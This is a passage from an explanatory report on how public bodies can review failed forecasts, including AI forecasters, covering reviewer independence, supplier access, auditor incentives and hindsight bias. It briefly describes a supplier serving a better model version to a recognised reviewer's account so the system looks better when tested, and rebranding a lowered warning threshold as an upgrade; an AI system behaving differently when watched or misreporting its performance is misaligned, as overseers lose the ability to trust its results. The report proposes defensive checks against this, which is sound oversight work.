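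The system ranked pupils well, in that those it rated as riskier were less likely to graduate. To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers used regression discontinuity. The system turns each pupil's score into a risk category, and pupils just on either side of a cut-off are almost identical except for the label their school sees. If the label leads schools to give effective help, graduation rates should jump at the cut-off.

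Suppose pupils are labelled high risk if their predicted chance of graduating is below 80%. If the label has no effect and 81% of pupils just above the 80% threshold graduate, about 79% of those just below it should graduate. If 83% of those just below it graduate instead, the label appears to have raised their graduation rate by about four percentage points.

In Wisconsin, the researchers estimated that the system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but they couldn't rule out that it had no effect. This doesn't show that the system failed. Even a small gain would matter across a whole state, and the method measures the effect only for pupils near a cut-off. It would also miss any benefit shared equally by pupils on both sides, such as more attention to attendance across a school.

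Still, anyone who had checked only accuracy would have called the system a success. For a pupil to benefit, a teacher has to see the warning, the school has to offer help because of it, and the help has to work. An accuracy score measures none of those steps. Very effective help might even have lowered the score by preventing the outcomes the system predicted.

The researchers also questioned whether schools needed individual predictions at all. They argued that the state could target help just as efficiently by using information about pupils' schools and districts, because these strongly influence who drops out. A reviewer of a social forecast should therefore ask whether a simpler way of distributing help would reach the same people, as well as whether another model predicts better.

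### Crime predictions in Plainfield

The police department in Plainfield, New Jersey, bought PredPol (later renamed Geolitica) software that used past crime reports to predict each day where and when crimes were likely. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 of the software's predictions from 25 February to 18 December 2018, or about 80 a day. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type that was later reported to the police, a success rate below 0.5%.

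These were live predictions, which the journalists had obtained for an earlier investigation. The Markup compared them with the police department's crime reports for the same period and published the code and data, so others can repeat the count. It used only predictions for places that officers had not patrolled. Otherwise, the company could have argued that a patrol had prevented the predicted crime. But if officers tended to patrol the most dangerous places, the sample would leave out some of the best predictions.

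Software can have a low success rate and still predict better than chance, because crime in any one small area during one shift is rare. Suppose a town has 600 such areas, and one of them has a reported burglary during each shift. A random pick would be right 0.17% of the time, so software that was right 0.4% of the time would be more than twice as good as chance. But officers who followed it would still find no burglary on 249 visits out of 250. A reviewer could use the comparison with chance to judge whether the software had any skill, but the raw success rate is more relevant to whether the department should have paid for it.

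A police captain told The Markup that officers had hardly used the software, if at all, and that the department had already got rid of it, so the finding came too late to affect that decision.

### Who checked, how soon, and what changed

| Forecast | Who checked | Live or backtested | When | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech GDP | The central bank | Live | 2026, for forecasts since 2023 | The bank still leaves the final judgement to people |
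| Czech inflation | Central bank researchers and the governor | Backtested | 2026, after the surge | Retraining on the surge widened the ranges |
| ECB inflation risks | ECB staff, including developers of the model | Live | April 2026, for 2025 | The ECB has extended the method to GDP |
| Hurricanes | The National Hurricane Center and outside meteorologists | Live | During the season and in a yearly report | Forecasters began to use AI models during 2025 |
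| Wisconsin pupils | Academics | Live | After nearly a decade of use | Unclear |
| Plainfield crime | Journalists | Live | Nearly five years later | The department had already dropped the software |

The slow checks were slow for different reasons. In Wisconsin, researchers had to wait years for pupils to reach graduation age. An inflation forecast for a year ahead likewise cannot be checked until that year has passed.

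The Plainfield police could have checked the software's predictions almost as quickly as forecasters can check a hurricane forecast. Each prediction was for a particular day, and the police would usually have had any crime report soon afterwards. The department had both the predictions and the crime reports, so within a few weeks of buying the software it could have counted the matches much as The Markup did in 2023.

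## Who should do the review, and how independent must they be?

The people closest to a forecast usually know the most about it, but they also tend to have the most to lose from a bad verdict. A police department that checks its own crime-prediction software, for example, may find that it has wasted public money. The Plainfield police left the checking to journalists, who didn't face that risk but had only the predictions and the crime reports. With these, the journalists could show that the software failed but couldn't explain why.

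Institutions often call their reviews independent, but they use the word loosely. In June 2015 the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, asked Sir Dave Ramsden to review the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), according to the OBR's *External reviews* page. Ramsden was chief economic adviser at the Treasury and had helped to create the OBR. At the hearing recorded in the Treasury Committee's *Review of the scope and performance of the Office for Budget Responsibility* (2015), the committee's chair, Andrew Tyrie, suggested that the OBR was in some ways Ramsden's "baby".

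Ramsden considered whether the OBR should estimate the cost of opposition parties' election promises. The Chancellor opposed the idea, and Ramsden advised against it without consulting the parties. Tyrie called Ramsden highly competent but "manifestly professionally incapable of conducting an independent review" (*Reviewing the Office for Budget Responsibility report*, Wired-Gov, 2016). The government accepted all of Ramsden's recommendations on the day he published them.

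Ramsden may still have been right. Laura van Geest, a former head of the Dutch budget forecaster, gave the same advice when she reviewed the OBR a decade later. In oral evidence to the Treasury Committee (*The OBR*, 2026), she said people she consulted had feared the work would make the OBR look partisan. Her advice is better evidence than his, because she could have recommended the opposite without contradicting her own minister.

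### What makes a reviewer independent?

It helps to replace the general question with six that have factual answers:

- Who appoints the reviewer?
- Who pays?
- Who sets the questions?
- Who controls access to the data, the models and the staff?
- Who decides what to publish, and when?
- Does the reviewer share the forecaster's training and career?

A reviewer can do well on some of these and badly on others. Bernanke, for instance, had remarkable access to the Bank of England, but the Bank's governing board told him not to review its policy decisions.

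Funding affects independence even when nobody openly uses it as a threat. Van Geest told MPs that too little funding is a bigger danger to a budget forecaster than the government sacking its head, which everyone would notice. "That is the way to kill an organisation," she said of underfunding. Her review recommended that the Chancellor inform the Treasury Committee before making major cuts to the OBR's budget. A reviewer of an AI system faces a similar danger if the budget covers reading the documents but not rerunning the model.

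Access to information is hard to guarantee, even by law. The Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) explains that the OBR has a legal right to any government information it reasonably needs for its work. Yet the OBR's *Review of the March 2024 forecast for DELs*, which deals with departments' spending limits, found that the Treasury had not passed on some important facts. Information the Treasury supplied for the review showed that budgets already faced £9.5 billion of extra pressures in February 2024, when the OBR was questioning officials about their plans. If the OBR had known, it would very likely have dropped its assumption that departments would underspend by £2.9 billion.

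The reviewers did not claim that the forecast should have been £9.5 billion higher, because departments might have absorbed some of the pressure or found savings elsewhere. But the case shows that a right to request documents is not enough, because reviewers can't request a document they don't know exists. Those who hold the information also need a duty to volunteer whatever is relevant.

People under review can also influence a report if they see it early. The Treasury saw a draft of the OBR's December 2014 forecast document and asked for changes that went beyond correcting facts. Some of the requests came from a minister. The OBR accepted some of the Treasury's suggestions, but the Treasury Committee found that these made no material difference to the analysis. The committee's staff established this by reading the emails, which the OBR had at first resisted handing over. The committee wanted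 a new agreement that would allow early access only for checking facts and quality. A reviewer could go further and publish every comment received on a draft.

Reviewers who share a professional background with the forecasters can still be harsh critics. Many of the economists in Aikman and Barwell's collection had sat on the Bank's rate-setting committee or worked on its staff, and several were scathing. A greater risk than leniency is that reviewer and forecaster take the same things for granted. Someone who has spent thirty years working with models in which inflation returns to target may not think to question that assumption.

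### What each kind of reviewer can see

The table compares seven kinds of reviewer, most of them from British practice.

| Reviewer | Chosen by | What they can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecaster's own staff (Bank of England, 2026) | Their employer | Models, data and records of past judgements | They are judging colleagues, and perhaps themselves |
| Internal evaluation office | The institution | Much the same, plus interviews | They share an employer with the forecasters |
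| Invited outsider with internal help (Bernanke, 2024) | The Bank's governing board | Staff, documents and policy meetings | The board sets the limits |
| Periodic external reviewer (van Geest, 2025) | The OBR's non-executive members | Staff, and people who use the forecasts | Up to five years pass between reviews |
| Parliamentary committee (2026) | The House of Commons | Written evidence and public questioning | It can't easily test a model |
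| National audit office | Usually set up by law, outside the ministries | Public bodies' records | It has few AI specialists |
| Academics | Nobody | Whatever is public | They can't see the forecasters' judgements |

Bernanke's review gained a great deal of knowledge with a modest loss of independence. Besides conducting formal interviews, he and staff from the Bank's evaluation office held working lunches with employees from different divisions and at every level of seniority. He also met the chairs of the relevant parliamentary committees. But he was less independent because he relied on the evaluation office for much of the analysis and his own experience was in central banking. He held background meetings with staff at every central bank in his comparison except the Federal Reserve, which he already knew well.

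The OBR's external reviews have a firmer legal basis. By law, its non-executive members must appoint somebody to review it at least once every five years, so the OBR cannot put off a review until criticism dies down. Kevin Page, Canada's former parliamentary budget officer, led the first review. His report, *External review of the Office for Budget Responsibility* (2014), includes a letter from the OBR's chairman confirming Page's access to data. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) carried out the second review in 2020, and van Geest, who led the Dutch bureau from 2013 to 2020, carried out the third (OBR, 2024).

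All three reviews were favourable. That may be because the OBR is good at its job, but an institution that chooses its own reviewer from among people who have run or advised similar institutions is unlikely to pick a harsh one. The reviews have still led to changes. By July 2025 the OBR had carried out van Geest's recommendations on independence and was working on the rest of his eleven recommendations.

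The Treasury Committee can open an inquiry on its own initiative. It opened its 2026 inquiry after the OBR's chair resigned over outsiders' early access to a report. It received 27 written submissions and held four evidence sessions. In *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026), a summary of its conclusions, the committee rejected calls for fundamental reform of the OBR and asked it for an additional ten-year forecast. The committee's report deals mainly with the OBR's role and the government's fiscal rules. MPs can ask why a forecast went wrong, but they usually have to rely on someone else to check the answer.

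The committee isn't completely independent either. Seven of its eleven members belong to the governing party, and it must approve the appointment or dismissal of the OBR's leaders. That veto protects the OBR from ministers, but it also means the MPs are partly judging people they approved. Parliaments also don't always use the powers they have. Van Geest recalled that the Dutch parliament had introduced a special day to debate what became of past budgets, and that it "kind of fizzled out".

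Academics are the most independent reviewers. Castle and colleagues could say bluntly that Bernanke's review had left crucial problems unaddressed, because they did not need the Bank of England's permission to publish. They tested a rival forecasting method on British inflation, but such a test cannot show what the rate-setters said to one another about the forecast.

### Does it matter who pays? An experiment with factories

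The best experimental evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the customer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for some plants but not others. According to 3ie, which funds and publishes evaluations of development programmes, 233 of the 473 plants in the sample came under the new system.

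The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so auditors could no longer win repeat business by pleasing a plant's owners. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated the measurements at a random selection of plants. In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. They reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

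The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from random assignment, from the fee and from the repeat measurements. But simple arithmetic shows how the changes support one another. Suppose a flattering report is worth £50,000 to an auditor in future work, and inspectors recheck one report in five and always spot a false one. The penalty would have to exceed £250,000 to make lying unprofitable. If the auditor couldn't win future work by pleasing the client, a much smaller penalty would be enough.

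Public bodies could copy most of this for AI forecasts. A central fund could pay for reviews, an official outside the forecasting body could choose the reviewer by lot, and a second team could repeat a sample of the work. Choosing by lot is the weakest part, because it needs a large pool of competent reviewers. A country may have only a handful of people who understand both inflation forecasting and language models, and some of them may have worked for the central bank or the supplier.

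Unlike smoke tests, forecast reviews also include judgments that a second team cannot check by measurement. That team can recalculate a Brier score or a bias exactly. But if the first reviewer attributes half of an inflation miss to gas prices, it cannot measure the true share, and two honest reviewers may disagree. The Gujarat results therefore apply most directly to the parts of a review that a second team can repeat.

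### Do independent budget forecasters do better?

There is more research on whether governments' budget forecasts improve when someone independent makes or checks them. This research is more about forecasting than reviewing, but it gives some idea of how much independence from ministers helps.

The economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011). Governments overestimated their budget balances by an average of 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Chile was an exception. Its finance ministry must use estimates of trend growth and the long-run copper price from panels of outside experts, so it can't balance the budget on paper by assuming that copper will stay expensive. Frankel and Jesse Schreger later found that eurozone governments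 were especially optimistic when their deficits were above the 3% limit, and that this bias was smaller in countries where an independent institution provided the forecasts.

Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues reached a similar result for the European Union in *Independent fiscal councils* (2019). Countries with an independent fiscal institution had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts, and kept to their fiscal rules more often. In *The OBR* (2026), a submission to the Treasury Committee from the Resolution Foundation think tank, Curtice, Smith and Stone also cite evidence that such institutions help reduce governments' borrowing costs.

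These comparisons are hard to interpret because governments choose whether to have such an institution, and careful governments may be more likely to want one. Suppose ten careful governments make budget forecasts that are too optimistic by 0.2% of GDP, and ten careless ones make forecasts that are too optimistic by 1.2%. Eight of the careful governments and two of the careless ones set up a fiscal institution that has no effect. The average bias will be 0.4% of GDP in countries with an institution and 1.0% in the others, and a researcher who compares the two groups will credit the institutions with an improvement of 0.6 percentage points.

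Comparing one country before and after the change avoids that problem, but the economy also changes over time. Laura Gardiner of the OBR told a UK Parliament committee that, leaving the pandemic aside, the OBR's forecasts had tended to be more accurate and less biased than the Treasury's earlier ones. This is the OBR's own assessment, and the Treasury's forecasts covered different years. Still, the studies mostly reach similar conclusions using different methods, and the explanation is plausible. Van Geest said independent forecasters feel less pressure "to look at the bright side of life".

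Independent forecasters still make ordinary errors. The OBR underestimated borrowing in 2024-25 by £65 billion, and pressure from ministers would not explain that error.

### When the supplier holds the evidence

A central bank that builds its own model can give a reviewer full access to the model and its records. If the forecast comes from a commercial AI system, the supplier usually holds the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and may hold the only full logs of what the system received and produced. What a review can find then depends largely on how much access the supplier gives.

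| What the reviewer gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The published forecasts only | Measuring accuracy, bias and calibration |
| Prompts, retrieved documents and every answer | Checking what the system knew and whether staff picked the answer they liked |
| Use of the same model version | Repeating the forecast with one input changed |
| A copy of the weights | Doing so without relying on the supplier, and looking for faults inside the model |
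| The training data | Checking whether the model had already seen the outcomes in a backtest |

Suppliers have legitimate reasons not to give reviewers a model's weights, which may be their most valuable asset, because a leaked copy cannot be recalled. The public body could instead ask the supplier to deposit a frozen copy of the model with a custodian both sides trust, and the reviewer could run tests there.

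Using the model on the supplier's own servers is cheaper but requires more trust in the supplier. A supplier that recognises the reviewer's account could, in principle, answer from a better version than the one the public body used. The reviewer can make this harder by mixing test questions into the ordinary work sent through the public body's normal account.

Public bodies can obtain access much more easily before signing a contract than after a failure. Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, list adequate technical documentation, access to the supplier's data and monitoring after launch among the points to settle when buying a system. The OBR case, in which it did not hear about the £9.5 billion, suggests another clause requiring the supplier to report any change to the model without being asked.

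Reviewers also need to think about whom they talk to. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the US Congressional Budget Office, told the Treasury Committee that his analysts spoke constantly to civil servants in the executive branch, but that he never spoke to its political appointees himself. This let analysts exchange technical information while reducing the risk of political pressure. Similarly, a reviewer could talk to the supplier's engineers but not its sales staff.

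The reviewer's tools may also make the review less independent. An AI model can read thousands of pages of logs quickly, but if it comes from the company under review, the reviewer is relying on that company's technology to judge its own product, and the model may have the same blind spots as the forecaster. A model from another company is a better choice, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Someone should therefore check a random sample of the logs by hand, including some in which the AI reviewer found nothing wrong.

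### What can audit offices do now?

National audit offices seem the natural candidates because they already examine how governments spend money, and ministers do not usually choose what the offices investigate. However, many of them lack experience with AI.

The UK's National Audit Office (NAO) worked with its counterparts in Norway, the Netherlands, Finland and Germany on a guide to auditing machine-learning models, which includes a catalogue of questions for auditors. According to the NAO, auditors need to understand the principles of machine learning, read the common programming languages, use suitable software and know something about cloud services. It also warned that public bodies without their own experts may adopt a supplier's model without understanding how to maintain it. When the guide came out, the NAO was finding few machine-learning models in public decision-making, so its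 auditors had little practice.

According to the guide, developers often focus on improving a single numerical score and neglect other requirements, such as transparency. For example, a forecasting developer who is rewarded only for a low RMSE has little reason to keep the records that would explain a large error.

In EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), 12 members of the European organisation of national audit offices examined their governments' readiness for AI. They worked through more than 92 questions on nine topics between May 2024 and December 2025, though not every office could answer all of them. Every country reported a shortage of AI experts and relied on outside companies for some of its computing infrastructure. Many governments said that AI had made them more productive, but they did not consistently monitor or evaluate their projects, and they often measured efficiency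 rather than model performance.

These findings describe governments rather than auditors, but audit offices have to recruit from the same small pool of experts. The auditors used some of their joint meetings to learn about AI tools for their own work. They also showed that offices with very different legal powers can ask the same questions and compare the answers, which could help when several countries buy forecasts from one supplier.

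The Dutch Court of Audit has gone further than most in auditing algorithms. Its framework covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, general IT controls and ethics, and its auditors have applied it to systems the Dutch government uses. But Brand and colleagues point out that there is still no standard procedure for such audits, and a 2024 international report found that no G7 country had adopted guidelines or regulations for them.

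The Dutch framework mainly assesses compliance and how well a body manages its risks. A ministry could do well on both if its forecaster was properly documented and secure, even if the forecasts were a point too optimistic every year. Audit offices can already do valuable work checking contracts, records and responsibilities, but many would need outside statisticians to test the accuracy of the forecasts.

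### The case for insiders

The forecasters' own staff know better than any outsider where the problems are. An outsider who wanted to rerun the Bank of England's August 2021 forecast might have spent months learning how its models fit together.

Even successful outside reviewers rely heavily on insiders. Bernanke and van Geest both warned that routine forecasting was crowding out model maintenance, a problem the forecasting staff were well placed to point out to them. Outside reviews can also help the staff, because managers may listen to a famous reviewer after ignoring the same complaint from a junior economist.

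Brand and colleagues also warn against audits done only after the event to raise red flags and punish people. They would rather involve auditors from the design stage, with the developers' acceptance. This makes the auditors somewhat less independent, since those who advised on the design will later review the consequences of their own advice. One solution is to have different people advise and review.

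Most institutions combine internal analysis with some external checking. For example, outsiders can check the statistics in the Bank's evaluation because Abiry and colleagues published their methods, but no one is required to do so.

The Netherlands has a stronger version for budget measures. The government estimates the cost of individual tax changes, and the independent forecasting bureau then tests whether each estimate is reasonable. Van Geest said the bureau would need far more people to produce all the estimates itself.

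A public body could divide the work on an AI forecaster in the same way. Its staff would score the forecasts, rerun those with large errors and write up the causes. An outsider, chosen and paid by neither the body nor the supplier, would then repeat this work on a random sample. If the staff had misreported 5% of a thousand forecasts of hospital demand, an outsider who checked 60 of them would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false report. The outsider should draw the sample only after the staff have submitted their results. Otherwise the staff could take care over those 60 and neglect the rest. If a central bank has only four inflation forecasts a year, the outsider can check them all.

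## Which incentives distort reviews of failed forecasts?

A reviewer who has full access and is neither chosen nor paid by the public body or the supplier can still reach an unfair verdict, because the reviewer already knows the outcome. The forecasters, officials and suppliers who give evidence know it too, and they all have reasons to prefer some explanations to others.

### How knowing the outcome changes a judgement

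People who know what happened tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975 in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted as Fischhoff, 2003). In the first experiment, students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave a probability for each of four possible endings. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the event had ended, with a different ending for each group.

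Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Across all the events, believing that an outcome had happened raised the probability students gave it by an average of 10.8 percentage points, with an increase in all 24 comparisons.

Knowing the ending also affected which facts the students thought mattered. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after some defeats. On a seven-point scale, one set of students rated the relevance of this fact at 4.3 when given no ending and 5.8 when they believed the British had won. Someone reviewing a forecast after inflation has reached 11% may likewise see a clear warning in a business survey that looked unremarkable at the time.

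Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff told students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the average increase was still 9.2 points. When he asked students to guess how others who did not know the outcome had answered, the increase was 8.7 points. A reviewer who asks what a forecaster should have foreseen is attempting much the same task.

Later research supports the effect but suggests it is modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. One, with 890 participants, succeeded, and the two later attempts failed.

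Outcome bias can distort a verdict even when everyone agrees on the odds. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose an operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. They found a larger effect, and it appeared even among people who said outcomes should not count.

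Reviewers are sometimes right to consider the outcome. Baron and Hershey point out that if a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. A good record of the forecast removes much of this justification, because the reviewer can look up what the forecaster knew.

### What reduces these biases?

Warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025). Roese and Vohs (2012) recommend asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently. In one study they describe, physicians who gave a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less hindsight bias than those who didn't, though the bias did not disappear. Two or three alternatives are enough, and people who struggle to think of more may take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened.

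Guilbault and colleagues, however, found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. But they averaged the results of different methods, so one of those methods could still work. Asking reviewers to write down two plausible ways inflation could have stayed near 2% would take little effort, so it seems worth trying.

Roese and Vohs think that expertise protects people from hindsight bias only if they get clear and frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do. Someone who reviews three-year inflation forecasts gets very little feedback. Delay also makes the bias worse. In another experiment they describe, people watched events unfold and repeatedly estimated how they would end. Afterwards, they correctly remembered how their confidence had grown but dated each increase too early. A rate-setter might therefore sincerely remember worrying about inflation in the spring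 when the worry began in the autumn, and only dated notes would show the mistake.

A public body could also copy Fischhoff's design by withholding the outcome from some reviewers and comparing their verdicts with those of the others. This might work for hospital admissions in an unnamed town, but any economist would recognise the inflation of 2022, and a language model might too if its training text covered that year.

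### What do forecasters gain by being wrong together?

A forecaster who has missed badly can blame a shock, which is often partly true. They can also reinterpret the forecast. An economist who predicted that inflation would "soon return to target" can later say that this meant inflation excluding energy, or that two years counts as soon. Recording the exact quantity and date in advance prevents this kind of reinterpretation.

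Incentives can also affect the forecast itself. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, show that economists who agree completely may still publish different numbers. In their model, an employer pays a forecaster partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity from being exactly right. Forecasters who make the same correct prediction share the publicity.

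Suppose 40 forecasters all think growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 25% chance of being 1% and a 25% chance of being 3%. If they care only about accuracy, they all predict 2%. If they care only about publicity, and those who turn out to be right share it equally, a forecaster who predicts 2% like everyone else has a 50% chance of getting a fortieth of it, while one who switches to 1% has a 25% chance of getting all of it. Forecasters will keep switching until 20 predict 2%, ten predict 1% and ten predict 3%, even though they all hold the same view.

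Laster and colleagues compared the model with twenty years of US growth forecasts. Forecasters at banks and industrial companies, which had the most reason to want accuracy, stayed closest to the average forecast, while independent forecasters, who had the most to gain from publicity, were furthest from it.

A public forecaster can expect heavy criticism if it is the only one to get a recession wrong, and it wins no customers by being the only one to get it right. Staying close to the consensus is therefore probably safest, because the forecaster can say afterwards that everyone missed. A reviewer can check whether staff moved their draft forecast towards the consensus, and whether they had a reason to.

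If a public competition rewards only first place, a supplier of AI forecasts may have an incentive to enter several models that make different bold predictions and then advertise the winner.

### How officials and suppliers protect themselves

Officials' views of a forecast may depend on what they did with it. Suppose an AI system gives a 30% chance of a flood. An official who didn't evacuate the town before it flooded will want to say that 30% was far too low. One who evacuated it when no flood came will want to say that 30% was a good reason to act. A single outcome doesn't show whether 30% was right, so a reviewer should ask for notes the official wrote beforehand.

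Staff may also adjust their findings to suit the boss. In an interview with Beck (2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that accountability almost always changes how people decide, but not always for the better. Sometimes they conform to the views of the people they answer to. If a governor has already told the press that gas prices caused a forecast error, the staff who then investigate it know which answer will be welcome.

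A supplier wants to keep the contract, so it may prefer to blame the customer's data or prompt. It can also say that a new version has fixed the problem, and test that version by having it "forecast" the episode that the old one missed. But the test proves little if the new version's training text describes the episode. The supplier can show an improvement only by testing the new version on events that its training text couldn't have covered.

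A supplier's claim of trade secrecy is harder to assess because it can be both a genuine concern and an excuse. A reviewer can at least list the questions the supplier refused to answer and, where those answers mattered, treat the cause of the forecast's failure as unexplained.

### Was it a blunder?

On 2 June 2026 the OBR published an evaluation of its forecasts for 2024-25, which had underestimated borrowing by about £65 billion. The next day GB News published an article by Sledge (2026), *Rachel Reeves under pressure as UK borrowing £60BILLION higher than first thought*. The full headline ended with "after OBR blunder".

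The OBR made both forecasts before Reeves, the Chancellor, delivered her first budget, which added to borrowing. The headline still suggests that a mistake at the OBR caused trouble for her. The article explains the timing and the budget's effect, and also mentions high inflation, interest rates and the energy shock. Its last paragraph reports that borrowing in the following year was £3.7 billion below the OBR's forecast, but the headline omits this success.

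The OBR's account is calmer but self-flattering. In its summary, the OBR says the gaps "largely reflected" the energy shock and the government's response, even though forecasting differences made up about 60% of the March 2024 gap. "Blunder" is unfair, but someone who reads only the summary could underestimate how much the OBR's methods contributed to the gaps.

The Bank of England had a similar experience with its first evaluation report. Eastern Eye ran the headline *Bank of England admits years of 'repeatedly wrong' inflation forecasts*, but the phrase quoted in the article is "repeatedly too low". That phrase is more useful because it identifies a bias the Bank could correct.

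Laster and colleagues observe that the business press celebrates the private forecasters who win its surveys and has good reason not to embarrass the losers, who might stop taking part. Coverage of public bodies can instead focus on their failures, and reporters quote the admissions in candid reviews. A body that reviewed nothing would avoid these headlines, which is one reason to require publication by law.

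### What punishment does

In 2012 a court found that the seven defendants in the L'Aquila case had negligently downplayed the risk of an earthquake, according to Mackinnon (2014), in *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case*. They were not charged with failing to predict the earthquake, although the case is often described that way. The defendants had attended an expert meeting on 31 March 2009, after months of small tremors and six days before the earthquake. Prosecutors said that Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection agency, had made reassuring statements that persuaded residents to sleep indoors on the night of the earthquake, Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal* reports.

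The trial judge explained the convictions in a 943-page document. He accused the defendants of taking part uncritically in a "media operation", according to Physics World. In November 2014 an appeal court cleared the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence from six years to two. The prosecutor complained that the ruling put all the blame on De Bernardinis and his agency, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* (2014).

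Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight*, treats the original convictions as an example of hindsight bias, in which the court assumed that the experts should have known more than they did. That may explain part of the verdict, but a court can judge a reassuring statement without expecting anyone to predict an earthquake, by asking whether the evidence on that day supported it. The appeal upheld only the conviction of the official who had spoken to the public, which at least separates the scientific assessment from the way he presented it.

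Even so, the scientists spent years under threat of prison before Italy's highest court confirmed their acquittal. Forecasters elsewhere could reasonably conclude that saying nothing or warning about everything is safer than giving an honest low probability.

A dismissal can also distort reviews. On 1 August 2025 President Donald Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hours earlier the bureau had reported weak job growth for July and lowered its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. Trump said the figures were rigged but gave no evidence. Revisions are routine because some employers send in their data late.

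This case concerned official statistics rather than a forecast, but reviewers judge forecasts against those statistics. If statisticians fear losing their jobs over a large revision, they have a reason to shrink or delay it. Reviewers would then compare forecasts with worse data and might blame an accurate forecaster for a miss.

### Blamed for a miss, then for a false alarm

Punishment can also push an agency back and forth between missing real threats and raising false alarms. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) calls this "accountability ping-pong". Critics blamed US intelligence agencies for failing to connect the evidence before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for reading too much into the evidence when they concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An agency can respond to each complaint by changing how readily it gives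 a warning, without getting better at distinguishing real threats from false ones.

For example, suppose that a system gives each country a risk score. The scores of stable countries follow a bell curve around 0, those of countries heading for a crisis follow one around 1, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The agency issues a warning when the score is above a threshold:

| System | Threshold | Crises with a warning | Stable countries with a false alarm |
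|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 50% | 16% |
| Original, after criticism for a miss | 0 | 84% | 50% |
| Better system, with crisis scores around 1.5 | 1 | 69% | 16% |

Lowering the threshold catches many more crises, but half of all stable countries now get a false alarm. When people complain about the false alarms, the agency can raise the threshold back to its original level. The better system catches more crises without any extra false alarms.

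Changing an AI system's warning threshold may take one line of code. A supplier criticised for missing a flood could make the change overnight and present it as an upgrade, so a reviewer should always ask for both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

Tetlock and Mellers expect agencies under this kind of pressure to defend past judgements, tell policymakers what they want to hear and obscure their track records. They propose that political opponents agree in advance on how to measure accuracy, and that rival camps make testable predictions and accept the results. They admit that nobody knows how much more accurate intelligence forecasts could become, so the benefits are uncertain.

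### Should forecasters answer for their methods or their results?

Under process accountability, people answer for how they made a forecast, while under outcome accountability they answer only for its accuracy. Judging the process seems fairer because accuracy depends partly on luck, and many psychologists had concluded that it also leads to better judgements.

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) report an experiment they ran in a ten-month forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They randomly divided 1,850 people into three groups and gave them 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All three groups received the same training. One of them, the outcome group, got accuracy scores.

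Half of the process group's score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the written explanations were. A hybrid group was equally accountable for process and accuracy.

The table shows the Brier score of each group's average forecast, using the 0-to-2 version of the scale. It also shows how often people who read an explanation changed their own forecast because of it.

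| Accountable for | Brier score | Readings that changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

Outcome accountability produced the most accurate forecasts, and its lead over process accountability grew during the tournament. Differences were smaller in comparisons of individuals, where the hybrid group did about as well as the outcome group. Process accountability produced more persuasive explanations, which matters for a public body that has to explain itself. When readers did change their forecasts, the changes improved accuracy 85% of the time, whichever group had written the explanation.

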